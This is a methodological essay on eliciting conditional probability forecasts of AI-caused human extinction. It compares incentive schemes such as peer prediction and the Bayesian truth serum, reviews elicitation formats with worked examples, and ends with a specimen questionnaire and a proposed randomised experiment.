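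The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, including AI extinction, but the experts and superforecasters still disagreed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. A wish to match other people's answers evidently doesn't remove every disagreement, but we can't tell from this how many participants gave figures that differed from what they believed.

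A simple safeguard is to ask respondents for both their own forecast and their prediction of the other group's. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose "shadowing" each question about the world with one about the other team's forecast. In a conditional survey, respondents would give their own P(U|c) for a flat fee and earn a bonus for predicting the other group's median. They could then predict a median of 2% and still report 16.8% as their own forecast, although the bonus would no longer reward them for thinking about their own forecast.

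Similar methods score each person against a combination of everyone's answers. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, found one such method competitive with ordinary scoring on geopolitical forecasts when there were few questions. Lehmann also describes a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events, in which the method improved accuracy over unrewarded answers about as much as scoring against the real outcome did. That is encouraging for rare catastrophes if the crowd's combined answer is better than the individual's. However, a forecaster who believes the crowd is badly wrong still has the same reason to hide that belief.

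### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, is meant to reward honest answers without assuming that people will agree. Suppose respondents say only whether they find c alarming. Everyone, including the organiser, starts with a 50% probability that c is a strong warning sign, and knows that 80% of respondents will privately find it alarming if it is and 30% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a respondent who finds c alarming should think there is a 66% chance that another respondent does too. One who doesn't should put that chance at 41%. The organiser turns each answer into the matching prediction, 66% or 41%, and scores it against the answer of another respondent chosen at random. An alarmed respondent does best by saying so, because the organiser then scores the prediction they actually hold.

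The proof that honesty is a respondent's best strategy holds only if the other respondents are honest. If everyone says "alarming" regardless of what they think, the 66% prediction always comes true and scores 0.89 on the quadratic rule, while honest respondents average only 0.77.

In an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) that Lehmann describes, online workers played a simple version of peer prediction over many rounds and soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more. Workers on a flat fee were more truthful. The comparison favours the flat fee, since honesty took no effort in this game and repetition made coordination easy. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that the players knew only the payoffs, whereas a real organiser could point out that honesty is also a stable strategy. Despite these limits, the experiment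 tested the payment directly on people and found that it made them less honest.

Peer prediction also requires people with the same information to reach the same belief. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), which proposes a variant without this requirement, states that "we know of no scenario where the common posterior assumption is reasonable". The assumption doesn't hold for AI risk, since Vincent and Stella, in the project by Rosenberg and colleagues, drew opposite conclusions from the same economic growth.

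The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, spares the organiser from having to know everyone's starting beliefs. Respondents choose an answer from a list and also predict what share of people will choose each one. They earn points for accurate predictions, and for choosing an answer that proves more common than people predicted:

information score = log(actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

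This favours honesty because people treat their own view as evidence about other people's. People who find c alarming expect alarm to be more common than the rest of the group does, so they should expect the group as a whole to underestimate how common it is. In Prelec's model, no other stable strategy has a higher expected information score than honesty, although others can match it. The original version needs many respondents and a list of categories. Eight superforecasters choosing among "under 0.1%", "0.1% to 1%" and so on would be far too few to measure how common each answer was.

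Most experiments on the serum have tested a simpler method, in which researchers tell participants that honesty will maximise their reward but don't explain the scoring. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works well at reducing answers that flatter the respondent. The table shows two of the studies in his review, both about giving money away.

| | Decision was real | Decision was hypothetical | Hypothetical, and told that honesty pays |
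|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Share of people voting for a joint donation | 40% | 81% | 66% |

People greatly overstated their generosity when it cost them nothing, so a respondent who wants to seem open-minded about AI might well overstate a change of mind. Telling participants that honesty would maximise their reward removed nearly all of the exaggeration in one study and over a third in the other. In the study of votes, though, the message affected only women and people who were new to such experiments, so it might have less effect on veteran forecasters. They could also look up the serum and learn that honesty maximises their reward only if the other respondents are honest too.

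A little evidence suggests that the scoring itself encourages honesty. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Nobody told them that honesty would be rewarded, but they saw their scores after each answer, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on.

The clearest test comes from a simpler method, peer betting, in which people bet on how many others will give a particular answer. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee explained the payments in full and didn't hint that honesty was best. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of marbles the experimenters had chosen, and could do unpaid tasks to see another marble from it. People who bet on the true box did the most tasks, followed by those who bet on their peers' answers and then those paid a flat fee. In this case, a reward based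 only on peers' answers still led people to look for the truth. But the method accepts only yes-or-no answers, so finding someone's P(U|c) would take a long series of questions such as "Is it above 5%?"

### Conditional markets and Metaculus pairs

A prediction market could trade the ticket on U given c, and the price would serve as the group's P(U|c). The called-off bet is even less attractive to a trader than to a survey respondent, because a trader has to put up money. Suppose the ticket costs $10 and a trader believes it is worth $16.80. With a 4% chance of c, the expected profit is 4% of $6.80, or 27 cents. If c can happen at any time up to the end of 2030, the $10 may be tied up for four years, and at 3% interest it would have earned about $1.25 elsewhere. The trader therefore has no financial reason to correct the price. We should expect thin trading on the rare, alarming conditions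 that matter most, and in a thin market one campaigner with a few hundred dollars can set the price. Most of the bets would end in refunds, which provide no evidence about who was right.

Some designs avoid waiting for the outcome by closing the market at a random time and paying traders according to the last price. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that a trader in such a market can gain little by trading dishonestly if everyone else trades honestly. But traders who expect the price to stay at 2% can profit only by agreeing with it, so this design also rewards matching the expected consensus.

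Even in a busy market, the price reflects why c happened, so it can make a helpful policy look harmful, as with the AI safety law in the previous section. Karger and colleagues avoided this in their study of pandemic policies by asking forecasters to suppose that the government imposed each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. No market can settle such a question, because no government will impose a policy just so that forecasts can be scored, so the study had forecasters predict other forecasters' answers instead.

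Metaculus uses points instead of money, so forecasters don't have to tie up any cash. McCaslin and colleagues posted a series there that includes four conditional pairs, each asking for the probability of extinction if one of their indicators happens and if it doesn't. Metaculus cancels the half of each pair whose condition turns out false. The other half stays open until someone can settle whether AI has caused extinction, and the series has an end date of 1 July 2100. Forecasters who want a good score would do better to predict events in the next month. Those who answer the pairs anyway presumably do so because the subject interests them or because they want others to see their forecasts.

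## Comparing the elicitation formats

A payment scheme cannot fix a badly designed question, so the choice of which quantities to ask for matters a lot. A survey can ask for the conditional probability P(U|c) directly, or ask for other numbers and have software calculate it from them. Each format tends to lead to different mistakes. There seems to be no published experiment that randomly assigns people to one of two formats for conditional questions about human extinction, so most advice has weaker support. Three labels can show the support for each piece of advice: *tested on such questions*, if researchers have tried the practice on conditional forecasts of catastrophe; *tested elsewhere*, if the evidence concerns other subjects; and *reasoned*, if there is only an argument.

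### Asking for P(U|c) alone

The main survey in *Conditional Trees* asked for P(U) once, and for P(c) and P(U|c) for each event. This format is the least work for respondents, and it is enough to calculate the ceiling and the value of information. The interviews left out P(c). McCaslin and colleagues write in their interview notes that they "also should have asked for P(c)", because P(U|c) alone can't show whether an answer is coherent or whether the event is worth watching.

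The format's main weakness is that respondents don't have to think about the world in which c doesn't happen. It also doesn't catch respondents who report the joint probability instead of the conditional probability, which in the running example means answering 0.67% instead of 16.8%. Wording such as "It is January 2031 and this has happened. How likely is extinction now?" can make that mistake less natural (*reasoned*). Respondents also need time, since the superforecasters' one-minute answers about 2030 events hardly predicted their 20-minute answers (*tested on such questions*, with eight people).

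### Both branches and the implied total

A survey can also ask for P(U|not-c) and show the respondent the P(U) that their answers imply. Suppose the forecaster in the running example answers 4% for c and 16.8% for the catastrophe given c. They then think of the world without c as the ordinary world, and repeat their original 1% for P(U|not-c). The screen shows

0.04 × 16.8% + 0.96 × 1% = 1.63%

which contradicts the 1% they started with. A survey that asked only for P(U|c) would never have uncovered this.

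The display is worse at catching forecasters who enter the joint probability instead of the conditional one. If a forecaster enters 0.67% for P(U|c) and again leaves P(U|not-c) at 1%, the implied total is 0.99%, which makes a serious mistake look correct. The mistake shows only if the forecaster has correctly set P(U|not-c) to 0.34%, which brings the total to 0.35%.

Seven superforecasters used such a display in the follow-up to *Conditional Trees*, so it is practical, but the follow-up had no comparison group. In the bag experiments by Aina and colleagues, putting both branches on one screen helped when the evidence was symmetric but not when it was asymmetric, as it usually is in catastrophe questions.

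*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) directly compares stated and implied totals in seven language models. Each model read short sets of records, such as a log of a machine's symptoms, and estimated the probability of an outcome, of each possible hidden cause, and of the outcome given each cause. Each answer came from a separate conversation, so a model could not adjust one number to fit another, as a person with a spreadsheet can.

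The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the direct answer and the implied one. Where the gap was large, the more accurate answer depended on the model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the implied probability was closer to the truth in 64% of these cases. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. Every model was less accurate where its gap was larger. This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

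A large gap is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer, but survey designers should not assume that the implied P(U) is correct (*tested elsewhere*). All the true probabilities in this test were between 10% and 90%, so it gives no evidence about very rare events.

### Counts of futures

Respondents can give counts instead of percentages. In a four-cell table like the one in the first section, they divide 100,000 futures among the combinations of c and U. Any whole numbers that add up to 100,000 give coherent probabilities. The cell for "both" also clearly represents a joint probability, so respondents are unlikely to mistake it for P(U|c).

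An elicitor can ask for the same counts in steps: "In how many of the 100,000 futures does c happen? Of those 4,000, how many end in catastrophe? Of the other 96,000, how many do?" Psychologists call nested counts like these natural frequencies. The meta-analysis that Binder and colleagues cite found that natural frequencies make conditional-probability problems much easier to solve, but those problems supplied all the numbers, whereas a forecaster must estimate them.

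Tversky and Kahneman's paper on the Linda problem includes an experiment closer to forecasting. People estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second percentage can't be higher than the first, but 65% of respondents gave a higher one. When other people estimated how many of 100 men belonged to each group, 25% made this mistake. Only 11% made it if they had first estimated how many of the men were over 55. In the steps above, forecasters likewise estimate the number of futures with c before the number with both c and U. This experiment is the best reason to prefer nested counts to percentages (*tested elsewhere*), though heart attacks are far more familiar than extinction.

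Rounding causes new errors. If the forecaster in the running example rounds every cell to the nearest thousand, the table has 1,000 for both, 3,000 for c only, 0 for U only and 96,000 for neither. P(U) and P(c) are still 1% and 4%, but P(U|c) is now 25%, which is the ceiling, and the table implies that catastrophe can't happen without c. With 100 futures, the single catastrophe has to go in either "both" or "U only", so P(U|c) can only be 25% or 0%. Even 100,000 futures are too few for someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance. The survey should let respondents switch to 10 million (*reasoned*), although a larger total may lead them to think the answer ought to be small.

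Counts also do nothing about a respondent who has misjudged the evidence. Someone who underinfers will simply write 200 instead of 672.

### From the catastrophe back to the event

Researchers can ask for P(c|U) and P(c|not-U), then combine them with P(U) by Bayes' rule to get P(U|c). Respondents suppose that AI has caused extinction and judge how likely it is that c happened first, then judge how likely c is in a future without extinction. Neither answer is on the same scale as P(U), so respondents are less tempted to repeat their P(U). They also have to consider how often c happens in futures without extinction, which people tend to forget when they are imagining how extinction would happen.

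The calculation depends heavily on P(c|not-U). In the running example, P(c|U) is 67.2% and P(c|not-U) is 3.4%, which gives a P(U|c) of 16.8%. If the forecaster rounds 3.4% up to 5%, P(U|c) drops to 12%. If they think "very unlikely" and write 1%, P(U|c) rises to 40%.

There is a less fragile version for forecasters who think extinction very unlikely. Nearly all their futures are futures without U, so P(c|not-U) is almost the same as P(c), which the survey has already asked for. It then needs only one more number:

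P(U|c) = P(c|U) × P(U) / P(c) = 67.2% × 1% / 4% = 16.8%

The respondent is in effect stating what share of the ceiling to use, so the result can't exceed the ceiling. The formula can still give more than 100% for pessimists whose P(U) is higher than their P(c). I expect vivid stories to inflate P(c|U) too.

Nobody has tested either version on such questions, so both are better used as a cross-check on a few important conditions than as the main format (*reasoned*).

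### Multipliers and experiments on dependence

Respondents can also say how many times more likely the catastrophe would be if c happened. The forecaster in the running example would answer about 17. This format avoids tiny percentages, and it still works if a respondent's P(U) has changed during the survey, since someone who thinks c is irrelevant will still answer "no more likely".

The ceiling still applies, and here it is 1/P(c), or 25 times. Multiplying the probability can also give pessimists a result above 100%, since ten times 20% is 200%. Multiplying the odds avoids this, but fewer people are used to odds. Forecasters are also tempted by round numbers, and one who says "ten times" because it sounds like a lot has lowered P(U|c) to 10%.

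The closest experiments come from risk analysis, where modellers need to know how strongly two uncertain quantities move together. Clemen and Reilly (1999) discuss practical ways to have experts assess correlations, while acknowledging that this "may appear to be a tall order". Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing Dependence*, compared six methods in two experiments. The simplest was to ask for the correlation itself, a number between −1 and 1. Other methods derived it from different judgements, such as conditional probabilities. Direct estimates were the most accurate and were mathematically consistent. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging several methods, or several experts, could improve accuracy further, with diminishing returns.

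It would be a mistake to conclude that extinction surveys should ask for correlations. For two yes-or-no events the correlation is

(P(c and U) − P(c) × P(U)) / √(P(c) × P(not-c) × P(U) × P(not-U))

In the running example this is 0.32, and the highest coherent value is 0.49. For a sceptic with a P(U) of 0.1% and a P(c) of 16%, the maximum is 0.07. A respondent who wrote 0.7 because they thought the events were strongly linked would be far outside the possible range. A multiplier is the closest format to a direct estimate that still makes sense for rare events (*tested elsewhere*, and only by analogy). Averaging the P(U|c) from a multiplier with the P(U|c) from counts has somewhat better support, but it doubles the work.

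The table gives the forecaster in the running example one plausible slip in each format.

| Format | Slip | Resulting P(U given c) | Does the survey reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(U given c) alone | Gives the joint probability | 0.67% | No |
| Both branches | Leaves P(U given not-c) at 1% | 16.8% | Yes, the total is 1.63% |
| Four-cell counts | Rounds to thousands | 25% | Only if it questions a zero |
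| Bayes' rule | Rounds P(c given not-U) up to 5% | 12% | Only if it also asks for P(c) |
| Multiplier | Says "ten times" | 10% | No |

### Whole scenarios

A survey can divide the future into several scenarios and ask for the probability of each scenario and the probability of the catastrophe in each, instead of asking about one event at a time. The follow-up to *Conditional Trees* did this for all sixteen combinations of four events, shown in blocks in random order.

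Unlike separate questions, this format can show how events overlap. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance that experts would judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and that AI would kill over a million people without an effective response. If both happened, their P(U) would rise from 0.94% to 6.2%. Multiplying 2.8% by 6.2% gives about 0.17%, so futures with both events account for nearly a fifth of their total probability of extinction. P(U) would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did.

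These figures are lower than the average relative risk of 23.2 that the same group gave for the AI deaths alone, but the difference doesn't show that the scenario format makes people more moderate. The 23.2 is an average of individual ratios, while the later figures are ratios of group averages, and two people had raised their P(U) in between. The scenario format's clearest drawback is that forecasters have to give 32 numbers, and a fifth event would double that.

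A survey with a few broad scenarios is easier. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports one that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast economic growth and other outcomes, first unconditionally and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and gave each scenario a probability. The survey took eight hours on average.

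Asking for conditional forecasts helped to separate disagreement about how soon very capable AI would arrive from disagreement about what it would do to the economy, which a survey of unconditional forecasts could not have done. Economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely gave a median forecast of 3.3% annual growth by 2030 if it happened, and those who thought it less likely gave a median of 3.5%. Karger and colleagues conclude that the experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects and less about the timing.

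The 2025 biosecurity survey and the mid-2026 survey of major AI risks, both described earlier, also asked conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's largest continuing survey of AI experts apparently takes another approach. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe this survey in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), in which a panel answers monthly surveys for three years. Karger and colleagues list LEAP among earlier surveys and say theirs differs partly because it conditions on explicit AI scenarios. Individual LEAP rounds may still include conditional questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the fourth round was about whether AI could speed up its own development, a topic that would suit conditional questions well.

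According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after an error over a question that involved predicting other people's judgements. The error is a warning about scenario probabilities, because the total-probability identity requires the respondent's own probability for each scenario. A prediction of how many panellists will choose that scenario can't replace it, even if both are percentages.

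### One condition per person

Researchers can randomly assign each forecaster one condition or none. Nobody then compares c with other conditions, carries one supposition over into the next, or adjusts P(U|c) to match a P(U) they have already stated. The experts in *Conditional Trees* answered random subsets of three or six questions, but this was mainly to save time, and each expert still gave a P(U) first.

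This format doesn't let researchers check individuals, so they can't tell whether a person's answers are coherent or who would change their mind. It also requires many more people, because individual estimates of extinction risk vary so much. If answers typically differ from the group's geometric average by a factor of ten, researchers need about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference between them. The format is therefore best for testing other formats or measuring anchoring, and it is a poor choice for a panel of eight superforecasters (*reasoned*).

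### Discussion and revision

In the Delphi method, a structured protocol that McCaslin and colleagues mention as related to their own method, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Other structured protocols include a facilitated discussion between two private rounds. The private first round keeps a confident speaker from setting everyone's starting point, and anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their answers.

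Discussion should help with conditional questions because it can reveal that people have pictured different events. Ana and Ben would probably discover within five minutes that they disagreed only about how often banks would freeze accounts. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests that two people who think in different terms should each forecast the events the other considers important, instead of both answering someone else's list.

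Discussion is less likely to produce agreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, four months of discussion hardly changed either side's forecasts. Agreement is also a poor goal, because people who see the group's median can move towards it without learning anything. The facilitator should ask people to compare their interpretations of c and their reasons before they see each other's numbers, and should keep both rounds of answers (*tested elsewhere* for discussion in general, *reasoned* for this order).

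### Which number people change

Coherence checks can make answers worse, because a forecaster can resolve a contradiction by changing a number that was accurate. For example, the forecaster who left P(U|not-c) at 1% and saw a total of 1.63% could remove the contradiction by changing any one of the four numbers.

| Number changed | New value | Relative risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| P(U given not-c) | 0.34% | 16.8 |
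| P(U) | 1.63% | 10.3 |
| P(U given c) | 1% | 1 |
| P(c) | 0% | None, since c is now impossible |

If the forecaster changes whichever box is easiest to edit, an excellent warning sign can become a worthless one. The final answers would still be coherent, so a researcher who saw only those could not tell that this had happened.

Karger and colleagues give the most detailed account of such a process in a survey about AI. They contacted experts and superforecasters whose answers looked inconsistent and told them they didn't have to change anything. They did not contact the public. They then removed any set of forecasts in which the unconditional forecast lay outside the range of the three conditional ones. For the main results on growth, this excluded 13 of the 159 experts and superforecasters and 140 of the 401 members of the public. Contacting only the first group probably explains some of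 that difference, and expertise may explain the rest.

After the whole process, the median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress had fallen in every group, for example from 3.5% to 3.3% among economists, while the unconditional medians hardly moved. People may have revised their conditional forecasts to keep their unconditional ones, or the medians may have shifted because some respondents were removed from the sample. The public's median fell from 3.8% to 3.5% even though nobody had invited the public to revise, so removing respondents can produce the same pattern. Only comparing each person's first and revised answers could separate the two explanations.

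Some of their checks tested more than logical consistency. One flagged anyone who expected AI progress to push an outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85% of participants. This is a sensible way to find typing errors in a growth forecast, but in a catastrophe survey it would single out people like Ume, who thought a system that revealed dangerous abilities in a test would probably be safe. A survey should question unusual answers only to confirm that respondents meant them, and should tell respondents so (*reasoned*).

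*The promise of conditional forecasting* instead leaves inconsistent answers uncorrected and treats them as information, on the grounds that an event must be informative if considering it changed someone's mind. This confuses the effect of the question with the effect of the event. A forecaster might start at 1%, think harder because of the question, and then answer 2% whether or not c happens. They consider c irrelevant, yet according to the formula it removes 7% of their uncertainty. The inconsistency is worth keeping because it shows that P(U) should be reconsidered, but it should not count in favour of c.

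Experiments on AI forecasters suggest that reasons matter more than arithmetic when people reconcile contradictory forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of repairing a language model's contradictory forecasts on 1,587 questions. The contradictions involved opposites, sets of alternatives, and events contained within other events, but none of the questions was conditional.

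| Method | Change in squared error | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the closest coherent set | −2.8% | All removed |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | +4.0% | All removed |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the original reasoning | −9.3% | Reduced by 82–90% |

Without the original reasoning, the trained model's improvement shrank to 2.7%. Removing contradictions can also reduce accuracy, as happened with the method that removed all of them. Surveys of people should therefore collect a reason with each first answer and show it again at the revision stage (*tested elsewhere*). They should store the first answers, the revised answers and the order of the changes, and researchers should publish results from both sets of answers (*reasoned*).

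### A specimen questionnaire

The questionnaire below uses nested counts, asks about both branches, and leaves the respondent free to decide which number was wrong.

| Step | What the respondent reads | Running example | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagine 100,000 possible futures (or 10 million, if you need smaller chances). In how many does AI cause human extinction before 2100? *The answer then disappears.* | 1,000 | Counts tested elsewhere; hiding the answer reasoned |
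| 2 | Here is a short description of the event, with one case that counts and one that doesn't. Which kind of case do you think is most likely? | One sentence | Reasoned |
| 3 | In how many of the futures does the event happen by the end of 2030? | 4,000 | Tested elsewhere |
| 4 | Suppose you learn in January 2031 that it happened. Would extinction seem more likely, less likely or equally likely? Why? | More likely | Reasoned |
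| 5 | Of the 4,000 futures with the event, how many end in extinction? | 672 | Tested elsewhere |
| 6 | Of the 96,000 futures without it, how many do? | 328 | Tested elsewhere, with mixed results |
| 7 | Your answers add up to 1,000 extinctions, and you first said 1,000. If the totals differ, change any answer or none, and explain which was wrong. | No change | Tested on such questions, without a comparison group |
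| 8 | *After the last event:* in how many of the futures does AI cause extinction? | 1,000 | Reasoned |

Step 4 allows a simple check on the numbers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* mentions tests of whether a forecaster's probabilities match their comparative judgements, and people can fail these tests too. If someone answers "more likely" and then gives a lower rate in step 5 than in step 6, they have probably misread a question. The survey should flag the mismatch before it mentions totals.

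Steps 2 to 7 apply to each event and take about 20 minutes per event. Five events would take about 100 minutes, so researchers with more than five should divide them among respondents.

### An experiment to compare two formats

A randomised experiment could test whether the second branch and the displayed total are worth the trouble. Both groups would answer in counts and read the same descriptions, so that neither of these could explain a difference in results. One group would answer only steps 1 to 5, with a prompt if the extinctions in step 5 exceeded the total in step 1. The other would also answer step 6 and see the implied total in step 7.

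The accuracy of extinction forecasts is unknowable, so each person would also answer several questions about rare events with known frequencies. For example, they might estimate how often a magnitude 6 earthquake is followed within a week by one of magnitude 7 or more in the same region. Researchers can calculate the answer from earthquake records, but few respondents will know it. The main outcome would be the average distance between the respondent's conditional probability and the true one, measured as a ratio, so that 2% and 0.5% are equally far from 1%. With 175 people in each group, the experiment should detect a twofold difference even if individual answers vary as widely as extinction forecasts do, and asking each person several questions would make it more sensitive.

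For the questions about AI and extinction, the researchers would measure:

- how closely P(U|c) matches the same person's answer two weeks later;
- how much higher P(U|c) is for an overwhelming condition, such as AI having killed nine-tenths of humanity, than for one about the weather;
- which number each person changes after seeing the implied total, and by how much;
- how long people take and how many give up.

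Researchers should not use coherence after revision as an outcome measure, because the display almost guarantees it. If the display helps, the second group's revised answers about earthquakes should be closer to the truth than both their own first answers and the other group's answers. If people mostly lower P(U|c) to make the total fit, their revised answers will be more coherent but no more accurate. In that case, researchers should record the answers they intend to use before showing the total.
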